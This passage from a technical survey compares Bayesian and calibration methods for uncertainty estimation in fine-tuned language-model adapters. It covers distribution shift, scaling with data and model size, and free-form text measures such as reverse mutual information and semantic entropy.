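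All these tests used image networks, but language-model fine-tuning sets also leave many directions unconstrained. In the multiple-choice protocol, the output layer's adapter receives one relevant vector of 4,096 numbers per question. The small Winogrande set has 640 questions, so its vectors span at most 640 directions and provide no information about at least 3,456 others. An exact posterior over the adapter would match the prior in those remaining directions.

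The practical methods are less exposed to this problem. Laplace-LoRA replaces the network with a linear approximation, so unconstrained weights should mostly lower its confidence, as in the one-layer example. BLoB's posterior is factorised and starts far narrower than its prior. An ordinary adapter trained without weight decay does not get MAP's full protection, because the matrix $A$ starts at random values and plain gradient descent leaves those values unchanged where the training data do not constrain them.

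### An early test on text

The best-known comparison of uncertainty methods under shift is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019). On images, a temperature fitted to clean validation data gave good calibration on clean test data, but calibration worsened as corruption increased. Deep ensembles were the most robust to corruption.

In their text experiment, they trained an LSTM to sort messages into ten of the 20 Newsgroups topics. At test time they mixed in messages from the other ten topics, or sentences from an unrelated corpus. None of the ten labels fits this text, so a good model should have low confidence on it. Ensembles again did best. Models with randomness only in the last layer, from dropout or variational inference, made more high-confidence errors than the ordinary network, and temperature scaling barely raised uncertainty on the unfamiliar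 topics.

That LSTM was not pretrained. A modern adapter is trained on top of a model whose pretraining data covered most subjects, so a subject missing from the adapter's training data may still have appeared in pretraining.

### From elementary science to exam subjects

The usual shift test for adapters trains them on OpenBookQA's elementary science questions. It then tests them on ARC, which is similar, and on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in many subjects. Lin and colleagues ran this test with Llama-2-7B and reported the following ECEs:

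| Test set | Ordinary | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (no shift) | 0.098 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.057 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.222 | 0.094 | 0.055 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.158 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| MMLU computer science | 0.342 | 0.164 | 0.145 | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| MMLU engineering | 0.384 | 0.161 | 0.128 | 0.223 | 0.204 |
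| MMLU law | 0.352 | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.253 | 0.165 |
| MMLU health | 0.342 | 0.174 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.129 |

Laplace-LoRA has the lowest ECE on OpenBookQA and both ARC sets, and Bayesian-LoRA has the lowest on three of the four MMLU subjects. On average across those four subjects, temperature scaling achieves 86% of Bayesian-LoRA's reduction in ECE and 83% of its reduction in NLL.

The comparison is not controlled well enough to rank the methods reliably. Temperature scaling cannot change which answer a model picks, but the temperature-scaled adapter has 44.4% accuracy in engineering and the ordinary adapter has 41.2%, so the two results probably come from different training runs. Bayesian-LoRA probably also benefited from label smoothing, which the copied baselines did not use.

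The probabilities were still poor despite better calibration. Assigning equal probability to four options gives an NLL of 1.39. In law, every method did worse, from 1.42 for Bayesian-LoRA to 2.12 for the ordinary adapter. BLoB also did worse than equal probabilities in engineering and health. Accuracy gains also carried over poorly. Bayesian-LoRA led the ordinary adapter by 3.9 points on OpenBookQA, but by an average of only 0.9 points on the four MMLU subjects.

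Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B. The paper introduces DALorRA, the method that masks rank components at random. These are the ECEs of nine of its eleven methods:

| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.098 | 0.145 | 0.325 | 0.384 |
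| With weight decay | 0.122 | 0.165 | 0.348 | 0.385 |
| Ensemble | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.189 | 0.268 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.089 | 0.078 | 0.145 | 0.132 |
| TFB | 0.045 | 0.071 | 0.153 | 0.163 |
| BLoB | 0.034 | 0.070 | 0.148 | 0.123 |
| C-LoRA | 0.065 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.303 |
| DALorRA | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.146 | 0.155 |
| SoRA (L1 penalty) | 0.087 | 0.074 | 0.139 | 0.162 |

Input-dependent uncertainty did not keep C-LoRA calibrated under distribution shift. Its adapter computes a different distribution for each question, which could help flag unfamiliar ones, but its ECE rose from 0.065 on OpenBookQA to 0.265 in chemistry and 0.303 in physics. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell from about 0.93 on OpenBookQA to 0.71 in physics, while its accuracy fell from 87% to 40%. The calibration likely worsened because C-LoRA learned how wide to make its distributions from OpenBookQA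 alone, and nothing in that training required wider ones for physics.

SoRA, a point-estimate method that uses an L1 penalty to switch off some of the adapter's rank components, had the lowest ECE in chemistry. Its lead over Laplace-LoRA, DALorRA and BLoB is well within the variation between runs, so a penalty without a posterior can sometimes calibrate as well as the Bayesian methods under a large shift. However, SoRA was less accurate on ARC-Challenge, at 69.8% against 81.5% for the ordinary adapter. Zhang and colleagues did not test temperature scaling.

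### A temperature that transfers

Samplawski and colleagues did include it when they tested OpenBookQA adapters on MMLU biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Averaging their NLLs over the five subjects gives:

| Qwen3 size | Ordinary | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.719 | 1.262 | 1.460 | 1.246 | 1.254 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.384 | 1.144 | 1.226 | 1.148 | 1.120 |
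| 4 billion | 1.605 | 0.814 | 0.858 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| 8 billion | 1.236 | 0.771 | 0.815 | 0.893 | 0.798 |
| 14 billion | 1.255 | 0.646 | 0.697 | 0.893 | 0.695 |

Temperature scaling has the lowest average NLL of the nine methods with each of the three larger models, even though Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature to OpenBookQA questions. With the 14-billion-parameter model, temperature scaling and BLoB had almost the same NLL on OpenBookQA, but BLoB's was much higher on the MMLU subjects.

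The image experiments of 2019 suggest the opposite. The difference may be because the posterior covers only the adapter. If the pretrained model has learned something false about physics, every sample from the adapter's posterior contains the same error, so the samples agree on the wrong answer. Temperature scaling lowers confidence whatever the source of the error.

Samplawski and colleagues consider MMLU a poor test of shift for the related reason that scores depend mainly on knowledge already in the base model. The adapters' similar accuracies support this. For the 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over the five subjects was 67.6% with the ordinary adapter, 68.3% with BLoB and 68.6% with ScalaBL.

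### The same circuit in another notation

Circuit Logic allows a cleaner test because each problem has two equivalent forms, a circuit drawn in text characters and a logical expression. Samplawski and colleagues trained adapters on one form and tested them on the other, which changes only the notation and keeps the reasoning the same.

| Trained on → tested on | Qwen3 size | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, BLoB | NLL, ordinary | NLL, temperature | NLL, BLoB |
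|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits → expressions | 0.6 billion | 0.831 | 0.829 | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.380 |
| | 1.7 billion | 0.784 | 0.664 | 0.518 | 0.508 | 0.555 |
| | 4 billion | 0.660 | 0.803 | 0.554 | 0.557 | 0.470 |
| | 8 billion | 0.823 | 0.830 | 0.430 | 0.412 | 0.395 |
| Expressions → circuits | 0.6 billion | 0.625 | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.622 | 0.637 |
| | 1.7 billion | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.655 | 0.661 | 0.671 |
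| | 4 billion | 0.613 | 0.625 | 0.773 | 0.848 | 0.676 |
| | 8 billion | 0.645 | 0.740 | 0.624 | 0.625 | 0.583 |

Adapters trained on circuits often transferred to expressions. On circuits, most adapters trained on expressions did little better than 61.3%, the score for always giving the more common answer.

BLoB's effect on accuracy is large but inconsistent. When trained on circuits and tested on expressions, it was 14 points more accurate than the ordinary adapter at 4 billion weights but 12 points less accurate at 1.7 billion. The ordinary 4-billion adapter's results also had a standard deviation of 7 points across seeds. The clearest gain came from training on expressions and testing on circuits at 8 billion weights, where BLoB reached 74.0% accuracy against the ordinary adapter's 64.5%. Temperature scaling could not have produced this gain. But BLoB's calibration was worse in the same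 test, with an ECE of 0.145 against 0.108.

Temperature scaling also failed on the 4-billion model, where a temperature fitted on expressions raised the ordinary adapter's NLL on circuits from 0.773 to 0.848 and its ECE from 0.266 to 0.293. The adapter was slightly underconfident on expressions, so the fitted temperature was almost certainly below 1, and it increased the adapter's confidence on circuits, where it was already badly overconfident. OpenBookQA adapters are overconfident from the start, so their fitted temperatures are above 1, which happens to be the right direction of correction for MMLU too. Success on MMLU therefore doesn't guarantee that a temperature will transfer to other kinds of shift.

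BLoB's NLL of 0.676 was better than either, but always giving the more common answer a probability of 0.613 would have scored 0.667. Only TFB beat that, with 0.650.

### Noisy scans and the detection of shift

The benchmark's remaining shift test adds random noise to the medical images in SLAKE, with a standard deviation between 1 and 128 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. As the noise increased, every method's accuracy fell and its NLL rose. Samplawski and colleagues measured the average entropy of wrong predictions at the highest noise level. The ordinary adapter and the one with weight decay had low entropy, which means their wrong predictions were confident. BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA had much higher entropy, but so did temperature scaling.

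That is good evidence that these methods are less overconfident on noisy scans, but it is not evidence that they detect the noise. A model that assigned "yes" and "no" equal probability for every image, clean or noisy, would have the highest possible entropy and detect nothing. A detection test would measure the AUROC for distinguishing noisy images from clean ones by the model's uncertainty.

Such a test should also score the disagreement among posterior samples separately, because temperature scaling can raise total entropy but cannot create disagreement. If the disagreement separated noisy scans from clean ones better than the entropy of a temperature-scaled adapter did, the extra runs of the network would have provided information that rescaling cannot.

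Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on out-of-scope requests, which is still a more direct test of detection than any of these adapter experiments. But SNGP's success on those requests may not carry over to the common adapter posteriors, because they don't measure distance from the training data as SNGP is designed to do.

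## How the benefit changes with more data and larger models

A posterior narrows with more training data, so averaging over it should help most when data are scarce. Experiments on language models broadly show this pattern, although overtraining on small datasets explains part of it. The effect of model size is less obvious. A larger network has more weights whose values are uncertain, but separately trained copies of it usually differ less in their predictions than copies of a small network do.

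### The expected rate

In Bayesian linear regression, the rate has a simple form. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, show that after $N$ examples, the epistemic part of the entropy at an input with features $\phi$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2N}\,\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features. For inputs like the training ones, $\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi$ averages to the number of weights $P$, so the average epistemic uncertainty is about $P/2N$. With 10 weights and 1,000 examples it is 0.005, and ten times as much data cuts it to 0.0005.

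Neural networks violate the assumptions behind this result, because many different weight settings compute the same function and there may be more weights than examples. Singular learning theory, which covers such models, keeps the $1/N$ rate for the expected excess loss but replaces $P/2$ with a coefficient that nobody knows how to calculate for most deep networks.

### Speech models on 5% to 100% of the text

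Xue and colleagues trained their Bayesian speech models on random subsets of the 15 million words. For each weight, they divided the size of the posterior mean by the posterior standard deviation, and they reported the median of this ratio:

| Share of the training text | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 1.1 | 3.3 |

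If the means stayed the same and the standard deviations fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, twenty times as much text would multiply the ratio of mean to standard deviation by 4.5. The ratio rose about 3.7-fold in the LSTM and 5.5-fold in the Transformer, so the posteriors narrowed at roughly the expected rate. Many of the LSTM's weights were still uncertain. At a ratio of 1.1, a weight has a 14% posterior probability of having the opposite sign to its mean.

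These ratios describe the weights rather than the predictions. A weight can be very uncertain but hardly affect the network's output, and these models used only the mean weights to make predictions. Xue and colleagues report lower perplexity and significantly fewer word errors than the plain baselines on every subset. They plot these gains but don't tabulate them, and they don't mention a trend towards larger gains on smaller subsets in their discussion.

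Their two corpora allow a rough check of whether the benefit is larger with less training text. On AMI, with 15 million words of training text, the best single Bayesian LSTM closed 7% of the gap between the plain model's word error and the lowest error possible from the 20 candidates. On LRS2, with 2.5 million words, it closed 5%. For the Transformer, the figures were 2% on AMI and 5% on LRS2. The smaller corpus therefore showed a larger benefit for the Transformer but a smaller one for the LSTM. The corpora also differ in much more than size, so these results are little evidence that the benefit is larger with less text.

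Xue and colleagues also varied network width and concluded that larger models have more uncertain weights. The LSTM's ratio fell from 5.1 at a width of 128 to 1.1 at 1,024, but it rose again to 2.0 at 2,048. The Transformer's ratio also rose at the largest widths. Weights in wider layers also tend to be smaller, which lowers the ratio even when the standard deviations don't change.

### Adapters trained on 160 to 10,234 questions

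Samplawski and colleagues ran the clearest test of how the benefit for adapters changes with data size. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on nested Winogrande training sets of 160, 640, 2,558 and 10,234 questions, and used the same test questions each time. With few training questions, the Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores than an ordinary adapter trained with or without weight decay. With 10,234 questions, all methods performed about equally well.

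BLoB's benefit was much smaller with more data. With 640 questions, its NLL was 2.0 lower than the ordinary adapter's. With 10,234 questions, the ordinary adapter's NLL was only 0.36, so no method could have lowered it by more than that.

However, the number of passes through the data also varied with the size of the set. Every run lasted 5,000 steps of four questions, which is 125 passes through the smallest set and only two through the largest. Some of the posterior's apparent benefit on small sets therefore comes from protecting against excessive repetition. This effect is probably large, since training for fewer passes removed most of the ordinary adapter's excess NLL in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Giving every subset the same number of passes would show how much of the benefit comes from scarce data alone.

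A Bayesian adapter also helps less when the pretrained model is larger. On ARC-Challenge, moving from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters lowered the ordinary adapter's NLL from 3.96 to 1.97 and BLoB's from 0.90 to 0.63. BLoB's advantage over temperature scaling shrank from 0.16 to 0.02, and at 14 billion parameters temperature scaling had the lower NLL. Changing the adapter's rank, which also changes how many weights the posterior covers, had little effect on the order of the methods.

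### Averaging inside a wide network

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers an explanation for the agreement between large networks. It starts with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose half of all trained networks give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. Now put the networks into random groups, average the predictions within each group, and treat each group as a single model:

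| Networks in each group | Disagreement between groups | Average entropy of a group's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.509 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.660 |

The total entropy is 0.693 in every row because the overall prediction is always 0.5. The usual decomposition counts the middle column as epistemic uncertainty and the last as aleatoric. Larger groups therefore make nearly all the uncertainty look aleatoric, although the networks have no more information than before. As the groups grow without limit, each group's prediction approaches the same average, so the disagreement between groups goes to zero.

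Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network behaves like an ensemble because its layers sum the contributions of many units, much as an ensemble averages its members. Two wide networks might then agree because each has already averaged over many different sub-models.

Kirsch relates this to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which, on this account, training leads every random initialisation to the same function. That goes slightly too far. In the standard theory for squared loss, the final function is

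$$f(x)=f_0(x)+K_{xX}K_{XX}^{-1}\big(\mathbf y-f_0(X)\big),$$

where the kernel $K$ is the same for every network but the starting function $f_0$ is random. The networks all fit the training data, but away from the data they can still disagree unless their initial outputs are close to zero.

Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of one to twelve. Larger groups disagreed less with one another about photographs of house numbers, which are unlike anything in CIFAR-10, and disagreement became a slightly worse way to tell the two kinds of image apart. In a second experiment, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits and made the networks up to 64 times wider. Disagreement fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same. Detection of unfamiliar images still improved slightly, because it depends on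 how images rank by disagreement, not on the amount of disagreement.

### Extracting sub-models

If a wide network contains an ensemble, it should be possible to separate the members. Kirsch took one of the widest digit classifiers and trained ten masks, each keeping a different part of every weight matrix. The training objective rewarded low error on the training images and differences between the masks. The ten sub-models disagreed with each other almost as much as the members of an ensemble of separately trained networks.

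This result fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, as Kirsch acknowledges. The procedure explicitly searched for different masks, so it may have created some of the disagreement it found. The extracted ensemble was also worse than the original network at detecting unfamiliar images when both used the entropy of their predictions.

In larger image classifiers, Kirsch removed the final averaging over image regions and treated each region's prediction as an ensemble member. When the ResNet classifiers could reject the most uncertain images, the largest extracted ensembles improved accuracy and negative log-likelihood (NLL) but worsened calibration. After temperature scaling, they helped only among the least uncertain images. The regions share every weight, so their predictions disagree because they use different views of the same image, not because of uncertainty about which model is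 right.

None of these experiments used a language model, so they leave open whether width has the same effect on text.

### Power laws for uncertainty

Rosso and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that even very large datasets typically leave a meaningful amount of epistemic uncertainty. They measured how disagreement changes with the amount of training data $N$, mostly in image classifiers, using dropout, ensembles and several approximate posteriors. Disagreement usually followed a power law $N^{\gamma}$.

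The exponent $\gamma$ determines how quickly uncertainty falls as data grows. Ten times as much data leaves a tenth of the uncertainty when $\gamma=-1$, as in linear regression, but 63% of it when $\gamma=-0.2$. Rosso and colleagues found that the exponent varied unpredictably with the architecture and training settings. In one case, combining dropout with an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss made disagreement grow with more data. Several of their fits use only four training sets, ranging from a quarter of the data to all of it, and many curves look like a power law over such a short range. The evidence for a power law is stronger on a toy problem, which has twelve training sets of 100 to a million examples.

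Their two language experiments give different results. They trained a GPT-2 model on modular addition, such as finding the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by 97, and used dropout to estimate uncertainty. As the share of problems used for training rose from 5% to 90%, disagreement followed a clear power law, apart from a slight increase at the end. But this task has exact answers and a tiny vocabulary, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary text.

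The other experiment applied Laplace-LoRA to Phi-2, a pretrained language model, on ARC and a dataset of paired questions. Uncertainty stayed flat as the number of fine-tuning examples grew. Rosso and colleagues suggest that uncertainty had already saturated during pretraining on massive amounts of text. The prior could also be responsible, since it largely sets the width of a Laplace posterior when the model is confident in its training answers. In their tests of the Laplace approximation on a small network, uncertainty approached the $1/N$ rate only once the data outweighed the prior, which supports this second explanation.

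### Do the two findings conflict?

Kirsch keeps the data fixed and widens the network, while Rosso and colleagues mainly keep the network fixed and add data. In both cases, disagreement can fall steadily and still be far from zero.

Rosso and colleagues also ran a few tests of model size, and the results depended on the method. As the models grew, disagreement fell slowly in vision Transformers with dropout, stayed nearly flat in ResNets with dropout, and rose in ResNets trained with IVON. The IVON result may not contradict Kirsch's argument, which concerns width, because the larger ResNets are mainly deeper. An IVON posterior also surrounds a single solution, whereas Kirsch trained each network separately.

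Neither study measures everything a model doesn't know, because networks can agree on a wrong answer. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make this precise by splitting the avoidable part of the loss:

$$\underbrace{\bar L-E}_{\text{avoidable loss}}=\underbrace{\bar L-L_{\text{ens}}}_{\text{spread}}+\underbrace{L_{\text{ens}}-E}_{\text{shared error}} .$$

Here $\bar L$ is the average loss of the ensemble's members, $L_{\text{ens}}$ is the loss of their combined prediction, and $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The spread equals the reduction in loss from combining the members instead of using a typical one. No measure of disagreement among the members can detect the error they share.

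They measured the spread in 72 comparisons between public pretrained language models. Under their fitted laws, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the spread by 24–37%, depending on the model family. This is the best evidence that Kirsch's pattern extends to language models, though the decline is too gradual to call a collapse. The avoidable loss falls faster, so the spread accounts for a growing share of it in larger models. The size of that share depends on the estimate of $E$, which is uncertain.

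More text had less effect than more parameters. In small character-level models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained, the spread changed little after the first 25 bytes of text per parameter. This result is stronger evidence for Rosso and colleagues' claim that disagreement persists in large datasets than their own language experiments are. It also departs sharply from the $1/N$ rate.

With the same total number of parameters and the same training text, most ensembles of two or three models had a higher loss than one larger model, although the gap narrowed as the models grew. One larger model can therefore be a better use of computing power, even if the spread between ensemble members persists.

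These results concern models that were pretrained separately. Models that differ only in their adapters disagree much less. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of models from a shared checkpoint, taken about five-eighths of the way through training. Pairs trained with LoRA adapters disagreed only a quarter to a half as much as pairs trained by updating every weight. Sharing the earlier training also reduces disagreement, so the adapter pairs had roughly 8–15% of the disagreement found between independently trained models.

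## Free-form text

Most of the adapter results so far come from questions that a model answers with a single token. Generated text is harder to test because a long answer has no single confidence to compare with a single outcome. Disagreement between separately trained models can reveal unfamiliar inputs that ordinary probabilities miss. But simple scores from one fixed model often detect wrong answers almost as well, and few experiments compare the two approaches using equal computation.

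### From one token to a whole answer

A model computes the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences per token compound. A 100-token answer has a probability of 0.37 if every token has a probability of 0.99, and 0.13 if every token has a probability of 0.98. Neither number is the chance that the answer is right. A correct answer can have a low probability because it is long, or because many other wordings mean the same thing. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" split the probability that the model would put on a single letter in a multiple-choice test.

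It is also less clear what to average in free-form text than on a multiple-choice question, where ten weight samples give ten distributions over the same few letters. If each sample generates its own answer, the result may be ten different texts, which cannot be averaged. One option is to average the next-token probabilities at every step and produce a single text. Another is to score an existing text with all the samples. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) takes the second approach with a set of LoRA adapters, running each generated text through every adapter, regardless of which one generated it.

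### Two weight samples, one sentence

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, extended the entropy decomposition to sequences. For a whole text $\mathbf y$, the mutual information with the weights is

$$I(\mathbf y;w)=\mathbb{E}_w\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf y\sim P(\cdot\mid x,w)}\left[\log\frac{P(\mathbf y\mid x,w)}{P(\mathbf y\mid x,D)}\right].$$

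Nobody can compute this exactly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens. The token-level version, $I(y_t;w\mid y_{<t})$, applies the earlier entropy decomposition to the next token after a given prefix, so it needs only next-token distributions.

In the earlier example, one of two equally probable weight settings gives each token of a two-token sentence a probability of 0.9, and the other gives each 0.1. If only two tokens are possible at each position, the mutual information at the first position is 0.37. The first token shifts belief towards one of the settings, so the second adds only 0.15. The total of 0.51 is the sequence-level value, which can never exceed $\log 2=0.69$ with two settings. Weighting the settings equally at both positions gives 0.37 twice, or 0.74, which exceeds that maximum. The error grows with each further token, so a sum of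 token-level values partly measures length.

Malinin and Gales' alternative, reverse mutual information, swaps the roles of the individual and averaged models:

$$M(\mathbf y;w)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf y\sim P(\cdot\mid x,D)}\,\mathbb{E}_w\left[\log\frac{P(\mathbf y\mid x,D)}{P(\mathbf y\mid x,w)}\right].$$

It is practical because it uses texts from the averaged model, so the individual models don't have to generate their own. In the example, the sentence has an average probability of 0.41 and contributes $\frac12[\log(0.41/0.81)+\log(0.41/0.01)]=1.52$. If both settings had given it a probability of 0.41, the average would be the same but the contribution would be zero.

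### Detecting foreign-language input

Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020) ran one of the first tests of disagreement as a measure of uncertainty in generated text. In *Wat zei je?*, they trained a Transformer with dropout to translate German into English, then gave it Dutch, which shares many words with German. They used Monte Carlo dropout to translate each sentence several times and compared the translations using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for overlapping words and phrases. Their uncertainty measure adds up $(1-\mathrm{BLEU})^2$ over pairs of translations, so a pair with a BLEU of 0.8 contributes 0.04 and a pair with 0.2 contributes 0.64.

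Xiao and colleagues tested a translation model on a mixture of 3,000 German and 3,000 Dutch sentences. The half whose translations differed least across dropout masks scored almost as well as the German sentences alone. Averaging the probability of one translation over the masks worked much worse, so the benefit came from comparing the translated texts. The researchers did not compare this method with measuring disagreement among translations sampled from one fixed network.

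Malinin and Gales used ensembles of ten separately trained English–German models. The table gives the AUROC for telling unusual inputs from ordinary written English:

| Unusual input | Total uncertainty | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of spoken English | 0.741 | 0.750 |
| English with the words scrambled | 0.827 | 0.965 |
| French | 0.217 | 0.796 |
| German | 0.349 | 0.892 |

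An AUROC below 0.5 means the ensemble was less uncertain on French and German than on English. The models tended to copy foreign words into the output with high confidence, but they differed in the exact probabilities they gave to the copied text. Reverse mutual information detected this difference.

Total uncertainty was better at finding poor translations of ordinary English. On a scale where 0% is a random ranking and 100% a perfect one, it scored 45.8%, against 28.9% for reverse mutual information, which measures disagreement between models. Disagreement is therefore more useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs than mistakes on familiar ones. Adapters on a shared base model disagree much less than these ten models, each of which had its own full training run.

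The ensemble translated slightly better when it averaged probabilities token by token (a BLEU of 30.1 on a 100-point scale) than when it averaged whole-sentence probabilities (29.9), and both methods beat a single model (28.8). Sentence-level averaging is the proper Bayesian calculation, but Malinin and Gales suspect that token-level averaging suits beam search, which builds a translation one token at a time while keeping a few promising candidates.

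### Choosing a text with a posterior

Minimum Bayes risk decoding generates several candidate texts and picks the one most similar, on average, to the others. If eight of ten translations are close variants and two are odd, it picks one of the eight. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) generated the candidates with four sets of weights sampled from a posterior, instead of with one model. They learned the posteriors with IVON, and within each comparison every method used the same number of similarity calculations.

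| Task and score | Mean weights | Four samples from one posterior | Four separate training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma-2B, English–German (BLEU) | 19.73 | 20.89 | 21.24 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma-2B, Turkish–English (BLEU) | 15.27 | 15.66 | 15.63 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma-2B, news summaries (ROUGE-1) | 33.04 | 33.39 | 33.37 |
| Trained from scratch, English–German (BLEU) | 27.53 | 27.52 | 28.99 |
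| Trained from scratch, German–English (BLEU) | 36.07 | 35.78 | 38.30 |

ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with a reference summary. The models trained from scratch used beam search here.

A single Gaussian posterior improved the fine-tuned model's output without extra computation during decoding. It did not help models trained from scratch, whereas separate training runs clearly did. The summarization result is less impressive than it looks, because an ordinary adapter trained with AdamW scored 33.63, higher than any of the three. The adapter also beat the pooled posterior samples, 27.5 to 26.1, on an automatic check of whether summaries agree with their sources.

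Daheim and colleagues found that the gains rose with the variety of the models' outputs. Widening the Gaussian could improve results, which is the opposite of the cold posterior effect, plausibly because this kind of decoding discards odd candidates and so can tolerate some bad weight samples.

### Perturbed weights and mathematical reasoning

*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses weight noise to detect wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The unperturbed model writes the solution. TokUR then estimates each token's uncertainty using two noisy copies of the model and sums these uncertainties over the solution. The noise has rank 8 and is added to the query and key matrices of the attention layers. Its standard deviation of 0.1 was chosen by hand and does not reflect which weights the training data left uncertain, so the noise distribution is a posterior only in a loose sense.

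TokUR's AUROC on competition problems from MATH500 was 0.806 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, against 0.554 for the model's log-likelihood. But that baseline was an average per token, while TokUR was a sum. Zhang and colleagues also report the summed log-likelihood and the length of the solution on its own:

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | DeepScaleR (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
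| Length alone | 0.763 | 0.657 | 0.787 |
| Summed log-likelihood, one model | 0.794 | 0.737 | 0.826 |
| TokUR, total uncertainty | 0.806 | 0.751 | 0.836 |
| TokUR, epistemic uncertainty | 0.797 | 0.718 | 0.829 |

Long solutions are more often wrong, and most of TokUR's apparent advantage comes from that. Against the summed log-likelihood, the gain is about 0.01.

Dividing the scores by length shows more clearly what the weight noise adds. On MATH500, TokUR's aleatoric part then has an AUROC of 0.570, almost the same as the 0.571 from the ordinary model's entropy. The epistemic part reaches 0.616 and also leads on DeepScaleR, though not on GSM8K, so the disagreement it measures does add some information. However, Self-Certainty and DeepConf, two other per-token scores that need no weight noise, reached 0.712 and 0.718 on MATH500.

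In a test of factual accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 52.4% of the claims in the generated texts were correct. Keeping the half with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty raised this to 61.5%, but keeping the half with the lowest epistemic uncertainty lowered it to 45.3%.

### Bayesian-LoRA on longer text

Lin and colleagues tested Bayesian-LoRA, which generates its random adapter matrices from much smaller ones, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Test NLL fell from 1.75 with an ordinary adapter to 1.71 with one weight sample and 1.66 with two. Monte Carlo dropout reached 1.70 with four samples. Bayesian-LoRA lowered ECE only from 0.015 to 0.014, so the gain was mostly in prediction rather than calibration. On the 5% of tokens where the ordinary adapter was most uncertain, NLL fell only from 5.16 to 5.12.

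The temperature-scaling baseline looks faulty. It raised NLL on the validation text from 1.76 to 1.78, which a temperature fitted to that text should not do.

The differences were much larger on MATH, a set of competition problems. Here NLL and ECE are computed on the written reasoning, and accuracy on the final answer. The 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion parameters per token.

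| Method | NLL, 14B | ECE, 14B | Accuracy, 14B | NLL, 30B | ECE, 30B | Accuracy, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.165 | 0.122 | 49.8% | 1.096 | 0.090 | 61.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.960 | 0.107 | 49.9% | 1.021 | 0.089 | 61.7% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.810 | 0.071 | 49.8% | 0.904 | 0.071 | 61.8% |
| BLoB | 1.210 | 0.084 | 47.2% | 0.993 | 0.072 | 60.4% |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.513 | 0.058 | 51.1% | 0.721 | 0.063 | 61.9% |

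Taken at face value, this is the strongest result on any text task for using a posterior instead of temperature scaling. A single temperature achieved 97% of Laplace-LoRA's reduction in NLL on the multiple-choice sets, but only 15% on MATH with the 14-billion-parameter model. Perhaps the right temperature varies much more from token to token in a long solution than between multiple-choice questions. But the WikiText-2 result is a reason to doubt that the temperature was fitted well.

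The ordinary 14-billion-parameter baseline is also suspiciously poor. If its NLL is an average per token, its perplexity is 8.7, which is very high for text as predictable as a worked solution. Bayesian-LoRA would then assign the right token about five times as much probability, yet its accuracy was only 1.3 percentage points higher. Overfitting in the baseline would explain much of this. Better token probabilities in the reasoning are also not evidence that the model is less confident when its final answer is wrong.

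### Semantic entropy

The main rival to a posterior for free-form answers needs only one set of weights. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2024 that semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, is good at detecting made-up answers. The calculation has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if a separate language model judges that each implies the other.
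3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, weights the sampled answers by their relative likelihoods, or equally if the likelihoods are missing. With equal weights, three wordings of "Canberra" and two of "Sydney" give an entropy of 0.67. Five wordings of "Canberra" give zero, but would give 1.61 if each wording counted as a different answer.

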